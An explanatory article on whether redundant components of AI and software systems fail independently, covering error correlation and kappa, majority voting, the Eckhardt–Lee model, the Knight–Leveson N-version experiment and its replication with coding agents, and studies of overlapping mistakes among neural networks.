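# Whether redundant parts of AI systems fail independently under occlusion and distribution shift

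## What independent failure means and how it is measured

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that a system can survive the failure of one. Engineers have long relied on it where a single failure could kill people. An aircraft, for example, may carry three copies of a control unit, so that if one gives a bad output, the other two outvote it. If two components each fail once in a hundred uses, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same use only once in ten thousand. Developers of AI systems use redundancy for the same reason, but their components learn the job from data, often similar data, and it is far from obvious that such components fail independently.

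Take a car that has to notice a pedestrian. Its designers can build in redundancy in four ways:

- They can train several neural networks, feed each the same camera image, and combine the outputs by voting or averaging. The group is an ensemble and each network is a member.
- They can build one large network out of sub-networks, each of which can produce its own prediction while sharing some weights (the numbers a network learns in training) with the rest.
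- They can use separate detectors for the parts of a person, such as head, torso and legs, so that a visible head is enough.
- They can add sensors, for instance radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

Real designs combine these. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) lists six ways to arrange a car's perception system, from one network on one sensor to a committee of networks for every sensor. All but the simplest contain some redundancy.

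Occlusion means that something else covers part of an object or image, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, as when a car trained on footage of bright summer streets has to drive at dusk. The two can occur together or separately. A half-hidden pedestrian is not a shift if the training footage contains many of them, and dusk changes the whole image without covering anything. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that machine learning defines "out-of-distribution" by deviation from the training data. The distortions they study, such as filtering and lowered contrast, alter the entire image. The difference matters for redundancy because the van leaves the pedestrian's head visible to the head detector, while dusk can degrade the evidence for every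 part at once. Dusk can therefore be a shared cause, which is a condition that makes several components fail together.

### Two components

To put numbers on this, record each component's failure on each input as 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of that record is the component's failure rate, p. Multiply two records together, input by input, and the product is 1 only where both components are wrong. Failure is independent when the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

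P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂

When this does not hold, the gap P(both fail) − p₁p₂ is the covariance of the two records. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, ρ, which is the error correlation. It is 0 for uncorrelated failures and 1 for identical ones. A 0/1 record with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so for two equally reliable components the divisor is simply p(1−p), and rearranging gives

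P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

If each component fails on 1% of inputs (p = 0.01) and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both fail on 0.01% of inputs, a hundredfold improvement on either alone. At ρ = 0.5, both fail on 0.505% of inputs, and the improvement is only about twofold. In general, the improvement is 1/(ρ + p(1−ρ)), which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, adding a second component can therefore at most halve the failure rate, however reliable each component is.

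Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 doubles the joint failure rate when p = 0.01, from 0.0001 to about 0.0002. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that ρ has to be about as small as p before two components come close to the joint failure rate expected under independence. The example's ρ of 0.5 is realistic, since they found it hard to get below that with simple networks using data from the same sensor.

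All this assumes that the system survives if either component works. If the system needs both, correlation between their failures helps, because the errors fall on fewer inputs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each go wrong 5% of the time. Compared with independent failure, the measured correlation raises the chance that both go wrong from 0.0025 to 0.0167, which makes one step less useful as a backup for the other. It also lowers the chance that at least one goes wrong from 0.0975 to 0.0833, which makes a chain that needs both steps more reliable.

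### How many components have to work

With more than two components, someone has to choose the aggregation, the rule that turns several outputs into one decision. Reliability engineers describe many such rules as k-out-of-n systems: the system works as long as at least k of its n components work, so at most n − k may fail. If failures are independent and every component fails with probability p,

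P(system works) = Σ C(n, j) (1−p)ʲ pⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n

where C(n, j) counts the ways of choosing which j components work. Setting k = 1 gives the "any one suffices" system, whose failure rate is pⁿ. A two-out-of-three vote fails at a rate of 3p² − 2p³.

Choosing k = 1 makes total failure rarer than any other rule does, but it isn't always the best choice, because a pedestrian detector can raise false alarms as well as miss pedestrians. Suppose three detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and each raise a false alarm on 1% of empty frames, with both kinds of error independent across detectors.

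| The car reacts if | Pedestrians missed | False alarms on empty frames |
|---|---|---|
| any one detector fires | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| at least two fire | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| all three fire | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If a car brakes whenever any one of its three detectors reports a pedestrian, it keeps going only when all three report a clear road. Adding detectors under this rule increases false alarms. With ten detectors, the car brakes on almost 10% of empty frames. The choice of k therefore trades missed objects against false alarms, and a claim that redundancy made a system safer means little unless it specifies which of the two was measured.

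The step that combines the components' outputs can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the failure rate of a voted system as v + (1−v)Φ, where v is the chance that the voting step fails and Φ is the chance that too many components fail. Adding components cannot reduce the total below v. In the two-of-three row above, a voting step that fails once in a thousand uses would cause most of the failures.

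### Measuring overlap in errors

In this invented example, two image classifiers, A and B, each get 900 of 1,000 test images right, and their errors are distributed as follows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| A wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 images. Both are wrong on 50, so the error correlation is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44.

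The other common measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to test whether neural networks and people stumble over the same pictures. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, to the right/wrong records:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, here 0.90. Expected agreement is the share that two independent classifiers with the same accuracies would reach, here 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, the same as ρ. The two are algebraically identical when the components are equally accurate, so a reported κ can then replace ρ in the formula for joint failure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025)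 interprets κ in this case as the share of responses that one classifier would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement.

Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of independence because accurate models agree on most inputs anyway. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives 90.5% as the expected agreement between two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time. At higher accuracy, raw agreement is even harder to interpret. Two components that each fail on 1% of inputs agree on 98.02% of inputs if they fail independently and on 99.01% if ρ is 0.5. Agreement differs by less than one percentage point, but the rate at which both components fail together is a hundredth of the single-component failure rate in the first case and about half of it in the second.

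Kappa can also mislead, mostly when the two components have unequal accuracies. Suppose A is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and B is wrong on only 10, all of which A also gets wrong. A is useless as a backup for B, because it is never right when B is wrong. Yet κ is only 0.17 (and ρ is 0.30), the highest values these two accuracies allow. A low κ between a strong and a weak component is therefore no evidence that the weak one will help. Klein and colleagues show that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of the two classifiers is perfect, and undefined when both are.

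κ is also a noisy statistic. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. Estimating κ precisely requires enough errors, and a highly accurate component makes few. The same study reanalysed published comparisons of vision models and found that many of the reported differences were too small for the data to support.

### Why pairs are not enough

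Both measures compare two components at a time, so they don't capture how often three or more fail together. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) describes three classifiers that each err on 10% of inputs, where every pair errs together on 5% of inputs while the remaining classifier is right. Each pair has the table shown above. A majority vote is wrong on 15% of inputs, which is worse than any single classifier. But a system that needs only one of the three to be right would never fail, because all three are never wrong together.

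If the joint errors move onto the same 5% of inputs, so that all three parts fail there and each fails alone on another 5%, every pairwise table and correlation stays the same. But the majority vote is now wrong on 5% of inputs instead of 15%, and "any one suffices" fails on 5% instead of none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, puts the general point as a theorem: for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. He also gives a simple model of a shared cause. On a fraction π of inputs every component fails, and on the rest each fails independently with probability a. All m components then fail together at the rate

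π + (1−π)aᵐ

As m grows, the second term vanishes and only the first remains. Suppose each component fails on 1% of inputs and half of those failures have a shared cause, so π = 0.005. Two components fail together at a rate of 0.005025, three at 0.0050001, and a hundred at 0.005. The second component provides almost all the benefit, and further components add almost nothing unless the shared cause doesn't affect them.

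Pairwise correlations can understate how often all models fail together. Chen ran 67 language models on a set of competition mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them, whereas a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a second mathematics set and a set of programming problems also had more all-wrong cases than the pairwise correlations implied. It is safest to count joint failures directly and use ρ or κ mainly for comparing pairs.

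### The same inputs, the same answer, and the effect of combining

Error correlation and error consistency tell us whether components fail on the same inputs. They are silent on whether the components then give the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise error consistency for this, since it counts two different mistakes as agreement, and they propose a measure that does not. If one network calls a cyclist a pedestrian and another calls the same cyclist a road sign, the disagreement is at least a warning, and the car can slow down. If both say "road sign", nothing gives the error away, and a third network that is right loses the vote. (With only two possible answers, such as pedestrian or no pedestrian, the distinction disappears: two wrong answers are always the same.)

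One way to measure whether components fail independently is to look only at inputs where both are wrong and count how often their answers match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for 71 language models on four-option multiple-choice questions. The wrong answers matched about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but that is a low baseline because some wrong options are surely more tempting than others. Matching wrong answers still affect a vote in the same way, whatever caused the match.

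Whether combining the components helps is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the result is compared with. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) show in *When are ensembles really effective?* that a majority vote can have up to twice the average error rate of its members, but that it never does worse than that average if the ensemble meets a condition they call competence. Roughly, inputs on which a minority of members is wrong must be at least as common as inputs on which a similarly narrow majority is wrong. The trio with the 15% voting error does not meet this condition, but the real ensembles they tested did. They also find that voting helps most when members disagree often relative to how often they err.

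An ensemble compares much less favorably with its best member, which is the comparison that matters to a designer who could deploy that member alone. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 language models. On a hard set of exam questions, a plain majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member, because weaker models outvoted the strong one.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images. The best single model scored 86.29%, and a vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.70%. A hypothetical selector that always picked the best available answer would score 95.06%, so the vote closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the best model and that selector. On 7.1% of the questions, the best model was wrong while some other model was right, and the vote scored only 30.6% on these. On another 2.5%, the best model was right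 and the majority was wrong.

Voting can still help when nobody knows in advance which component is best. Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models read official hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. For substances with two or more statements, the models failed on 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs, and the majority vote failed on 1 of 70. The vote would have helped a team a good deal if it had picked either of the weaker models, but not if it had picked the strongest.

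## Why separately built programs and models fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem before machine learning researchers did. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, so copies of one program all fail on the same inputs. In the late 1970s researchers proposed N-version programming, in which N teams each write a version of a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system then takes a majority vote among the versions. The researchers hoped that separate work would produce independent failures. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complains that builders used "independent" both for teams that did not communicate and for programs that did not fail together, as if the first guaranteed the second.

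Separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Littlewood gives the example of a computer-controlled aircraft. Landing in severe wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) is harder to program for than level flight in perfect weather, whichever team does the programming. If one team's program fails, the aircraft is probably in a difficult situation, so the other team's program is more likely to fail too.

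### A model of shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) put this idea into a formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They treat each team's program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for a task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the chance that a program drawn this way fails on x. If 30% of the possible programs fail on an input, its θ is 0.3. Inputs also arrive at random, with frequencies that depend on how people use the system.

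Start with a single input x. The teams work separately, so the two draws are independent, and both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs (E stands for the average and Var for the variance) gives

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate under independence, and Var(θ) is the excess, which is positive unless θ is the same for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though their builders had no contact.

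Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and that no program ever fails on the rest. One version then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%. If failures were independent, the joint figure would be 0.005², or 0.0025%, which is a hundred times lower. The difference arises because the first version fails only on hard inputs, so once it has failed, the second fails with probability 0.5 instead of 0.005. The error correlation for such a pair is Var(θ)/(p(1−p)), where p is E[θ], which is about 0.5 here.

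Making the versions more reliable does not necessarily make them independent. The programs in the example are right 99.5% of the time, yet their failures are strongly correlated. Programs that each failed on 40% of inputs would fail independently if θ were 0.4 on every input. Chen's formula for a shared cause, π + (1−π)aᵐ, is the Eckhardt–Lee model with two levels of difficulty, in which θ = 1 on a fraction π of inputs and θ = a on the rest.

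These results are averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might produce. A particular pair can do better or worse, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. The derivation also applies to neural networks, with random starting weights and a random order of training examples in place of the team. Separately trained networks do share many of their errors.

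### When a majority vote helps anyway

A two-out-of-three vote fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on an input of difficulty θ. This is less than θ when θ is below 0.5 and more than θ when it is above. The table compares four populations of programs. In each, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs, and only the spread of difficulty differs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | Two versions fail together | Two-of-three vote fails |
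|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If 10% of versions fail on each hard input (θ = 0.1), two versions fail together 20 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but a three-version majority vote still cuts the overall failure rate from 0.5% to 0.14%. At θ = 0.5 the vote gives no improvement, though a system that needs only one of two versions to work would still halve its failure rate. At θ = 0.6 a three-version vote fails on 64.8% of hard inputs, and adding more versions pushes that figure towards 100%.

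Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting improves reliability on average if θ is below 0.5 on practically all inputs. Voting still does no harm on average if inputs with θ a given distance above 0.5 are no more common than inputs with θ the same distance below it. This weaker condition is very close to the one that Theisen and colleagues later called competence. As more versions vote, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs with θ above 0.5, plus half the share with θ exactly 0.5. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added.

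Even in favorable cases, assuming independence can greatly overstate the benefit of voting. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five versions reduces the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, while the calculation that assumes independence gives a reduction of more than five orders. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer would need 17 versions, not the 5 that would be enough if failures were independent.

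### Two different methods

In the Eckhardt–Lee model all teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let a project force its teams apart, for example by giving them different programming languages or testing methods. Method A then has its own difficulty function θ_A, method B has θ_B, and

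P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, again with θ = 0.5. If the same inputs are hard for both, the versions fail together on 0.25% of inputs, as before. If the two sets of hard inputs overlap only as much as expected by chance, they share 0.01% of inputs, and the versions fail together on 0.0025%, the same rate as if they failed independently. If the sets do not overlap, the versions never fail together, and the covariance is negative.

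For the covariance to be zero, inputs that are harder under method A must have no overall tendency to be harder or easier under method B. This condition is hard to meet because it requires the difficulty to come from the method rather than the task, and a tricky piece of geometry or an ambiguous sentence in the specification is likely to cause trouble in any programming language.

Negative dependence can occur, though. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a set of programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which Bishop's team could switch individual mistakes on and off. Some pairs of mistakes never caused a joint failure, because one made its program give 1 when a certain yes/no value should have been 0, and the other made its program give 0 when that value should have been 1.

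*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports two estimates of the covariance by Littlewood and Miller. It was positive in data from 27 student programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the second case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a current application. They still think forced diversity is worthwhile for a system that needs only one of two versions to work. If two methods are equally reliable overall but differ in how likely they are to fail on particular inputs, one version from each is more reliable on average than two from the same method. But a much less reliable second method can eliminate this gain, and with two-out-of-three voting a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method.

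### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

The student programs came from the best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, worked from the same specification for a simplified piece of a missile-defense system. Each program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Many of the conditions are geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

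The students worked alone in Pascal, with 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson ran all the accepted programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program. Each run produced 241 yes/no results, and a single wrong result or a crash counted as a failure.

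Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, recalculated the result and found that if the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs. More than half of these made at least three programs fail, and two made eight fail.

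Programs written at different sites still failed on the same inputs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Program 20 failed only 936 times in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Program 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs but was useless as a backup for program 8.

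Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 mistakes in the code, and about half of these involved two or more programs. One shared mistake was in a test for whether three points lie on a line. They do if the angle at the chosen corner is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their code differed, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

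Programs that contain the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the arithmetic has limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but joint failures on only eight inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports that many other joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Finding out whether two programs fail independently therefore requires comparing their failures on the same inputs, as well as checking whether they share a bug.

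### The dispute

The article answered several years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that a casual class exercise had made N-version programming look bad. They objected that the programmers were students, the task was small, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the work followed no strict protocol. They said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the mistakes before acceptance, and that their own experiments had found few identical faults.

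Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The students had finished their own testing before their programs went through the 200 tests, which checked whether the programs could enter the experiment. The UCLA teams were also made up of students, and their programs were also small by industrial standards. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none.

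They also pointed out that the UCLA group had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran that test on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument on the narrow question, because they concluded only that independence did not hold for their task, and a replication that included a critic is hard to dismiss. But the critics were right that the development process matters. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with a stricter protocol and much more testing, in which 11 of 12 programs had no known faults at the end. If only one of the twelve is faulty, no group of three can contain a faulty majority. Voting is then safe because faults are rare, but this gives no reason to multiply the failure rates of programs that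 do contain faults.

Bishop also suspects that the missile task exaggerates the problem. The programs combine many intermediate results with OR, which gives "true" if any of its inputs is true. A wrong intermediate value therefore changes the result only when all the other inputs are false. The same radar data determine when this happens in every program, so errors tend to become visible in all of them at once, even if the internal mistakes are unrelated. He estimates that this effect could raise joint failures by a factor of ten to a hundred. The effect is still a shared cause of failure and matters to anyone using the outputs, but a task with less of this masking might show weaker dependence.

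Voting still removed roughly 94% of failures on average. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 700 of every million inputs, and a vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, the vote would have failed on about 1, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

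### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Writing many versions used to be expensive, but coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, can now produce a version at little cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students, keeping the original specification, the 15 examples, the 200 acceptance tests and the million random inputs. Combining five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal) gave 69 attempts, of which 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests.

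Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

That is 3.7 times the number expected if the programs failed independently, while the student programs reached about ten times theirs. The lower ratio does not show that the agents' programs were more independent, because one very bad program inflated the expected number. It failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without it, the expected number would drop to about 30, but at least 419 observed joint failures would remain. Among the Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues expected 2.7 joint failures and observed 419.

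The main cause was again geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

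Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The part about circles seems hard rather than ambiguous, because whether points fit inside a circle has a definite answer. They did find a real ambiguity in two conditions that compare angles, where two equivalent formulas give different results because of rounding.

Writing programs in different languages did little to stop them from failing on the same inputs. In 146 cross-language pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Programs from different agent systems also often failed on identical inputs. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, changing the language or agent did not reliably produce a new method with its own difficulty function. These results come from one task and one program per configuration, so they don't show how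 much failures would overlap on other tasks, or how much the overlap would vary if the same agents tried again.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible trios and counted how often a majority vote failed on the million inputs.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Trios with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
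| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

The mean fell by two-thirds, which the paper presents as strong evidence for the method, but the lower rows are less favorable. Voting barely changed the 95th percentile. It reduced the maximum from 10,469 to 419, because no second program shared the rest of the worst program's failures. The number 419 appears three times in a row, which suggests there is one fixed block of inputs that a trio either handles correctly or gets entirely wrong.

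The published counts fit that explanation exactly. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and two other programs fail together on a further 10, then the 5,406 trios containing at least two of the 18 each fail 419 times, another 46 trios each fail 10 times, and the remaining 11,844 never fail. These figures match the reported number of flawless trios and the reported mean of 130.99 failures per trio.

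It also shows that most of the improvement came from removing failures outside the common block. Of an average single program's 387 failures, about 157 fall inside the block and about 230 outside it. A three-version vote removed nearly all the failures outside the block but only a sixth of those inside it, leaving 131.

The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts about that much. On the 419 inputs, 18 of 48 programs fail, so θ is roughly 0.375, and the formula for a two-out-of-three vote gives a failure probability of 0.32. A vote among all 48 programs would get these inputs right, since 30 of them do. If 25 or more had made the circle mistake, the vote would have been wrong on all 419.

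A team could also have avoided the block without voting by using any of the 11 accepted programs written with OpenAI's Codex, none of which failed on any input. But the team would have had to pick Codex before seeing the million test results. The acceptance tests couldn't have guided that choice, because all 48 programs passed them, including one that later failed 10,469 times.

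## How often separately trained networks make the same mistakes

Two neural networks with the same design and training images can still make different mistakes, because training starts from random weights. Researchers have measured how much this randomness reduces the overlap in the networks' mistakes, and whether using different designs or training images reduces it further.

### Sharing data, architecture and initialiser

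Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on two tasks: recognising handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) and sorting small colour photographs into ten kinds of animal and machine (CIFAR-10). The two networks in a pair learned from either the same half of the training images or different halves. Their architectures were either the same or differed by one extra layer. Their initialisers, the rules for drawing the random starting weights, were also either the same or different. The table shows four of the eight combinations, each of which the researchers ran ten times. The "both wrong" columns are calculated from the published correlations and accuracies using the formula p² + ρp(1−p).

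| The two networks share | Letters: ρ | One wrong | Both wrong | Photos: ρ | One wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data, architecture, initialiser | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% |
| data only | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 27.9% | 23% |
| architecture and initialiser only | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 33.9% | 26% |
| nothing | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% |

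Changing the architecture or the initialiser had almost no effect on the correlation between the networks' mistakes. Only training on different images lowered it, and statistical tests still rejected independence in every case. The lower correlation did not reduce joint failures, because the individual networks became less accurate. For letters the two effects cancelled out, and for photographs a pair that shared nothing failed together more often than a pair that shared everything.

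The loss of accuracy is odd because Gottschalk and colleagues gave every network half of the training data to make the comparison fair, and a network's accuracy can't depend on which images its partner learned from. Something else probably differed between the conditions, perhaps the number of images each network received. If so, some of the fall in correlation may come from less accurate networks making more scattered mistakes, and separate data alone could have a smaller effect than it appears to in the table.

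In the same experiment, the researchers tested whether shared difficulty explains the overlap. If it does, the correlation should disappear among images of equal difficulty. They estimated difficulty from softmax entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads it out. They added the two networks' entropies for each image and sorted the images by the total into eight equal groups.

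For pairs of networks that shared nothing, the correlation between errors was about 1 in the most confident group for both tasks. In the least confident group it was 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs, still too high for the errors to be independent. Image difficulty could still explain this, since entropy is only a rough measure of it and images within a group vary in difficulty. The confident groups matter more for safety. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too, so a system that relies on low confidence as a warning would have had none. However, these groups probably contain few errors, and some of those may be mislabelled images, on which two good networks would both confidently give the true answer and be marked wrong.

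### Networks overlap more than people do

A 2020 study of error consistency by Geirhos and colleagues provides a comparison for the correlation of 0.7. It compared human observers with sixteen convolutional neural networks (CNNs, then the standard design for image recognition), all trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The test images were line drawings, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

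On all three sets, pairs of networks had higher κ than pairs of people. On the cue-conflict images, two people had an average κ of 0.33. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had a κ of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, but only 0.07 with people. The highest κ in the study, 0.79, was between two networks from different families, with 18 and 121 layers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ensembles of CNNs may work less well than hoped.

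A larger study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The models included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and networks trained without labels. On sketches, most of these models made errors on the same images, whatever their architecture or training objective. The researchers then directly compared the influence of data and architecture. The table gives κ between ResNet-50, the reference network, and four others.

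| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another CNN, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, limited to tiny patches, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

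Stylized-ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of various artworks, so their original textures no longer help to identify the object. Training on these images lowered κ more than switching from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 did, though hardly at all for silhouettes. But on sketches and silhouettes, the errors of BagNet-9, which was trained on the same data as ResNet-50, overlapped with ResNet-50's less than the retrained network's did. So architecture can matter a great deal if it prevents a network from using the cues that other networks use.

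Some of the low κ values may also reflect differences in accuracy between the networks, which limit how high κ can go. A network trained on stylised images is presumably much more accurate on them than one that wasn't, and BagNet-9 is presumably less accurate on most kinds of image.

In the experiment with letters and photographs, Gottschalk and colleagues gave their networks different pictures from the same source, and the overlap in mistakes fell modestly. Stylized-ImageNet, by contrast, keeps the objects and labels but changes which features are useful for telling the objects apart, and most of the overlap on stylised and edge images went away. This fits the researchers' suspicion that networks fail together because they learn the same shortcuts. It also suggests that splitting one dataset between two networks would reduce shared mistakes only a little.

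### Newer and more varied models

Models trained on far larger datasets make errors somewhat more like people's, but a gap remains. In the 2021 study, CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, was among the first models to share more errors on sketches with people than with standard networks. *LAION-C* (2025) used distorted images designed to challenge models trained on web-scale data, and reported κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. Xu and colleagues compared models with people at matched levels of human difficulty and found that no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. Vision-language models, the group that includes CLIP, came closest most consistently.

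These newer studies compare models with people, so they don't directly show how often two current models fail together. Xu and colleagues found that under heavy blur, the κ between CNNs and people fell almost to zero, while the κ between vision-language models and people stayed exceptionally high. The two kinds of model therefore can't be failing on exactly the same images. But CNNs also did badly under heavy blur, and a network that gets most images wrong is a poor backup even if its errors are different.

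Direct comparisons between very different classifiers give mixed results. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of algorithm on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The errors of two CNNs correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other algorithms, which included logistic regression and decision-tree methods. However, Li, Sarna and Lin did not try to get the best accuracy, and weak classifiers may have particular flaws that make them fail on images better ones would get right.

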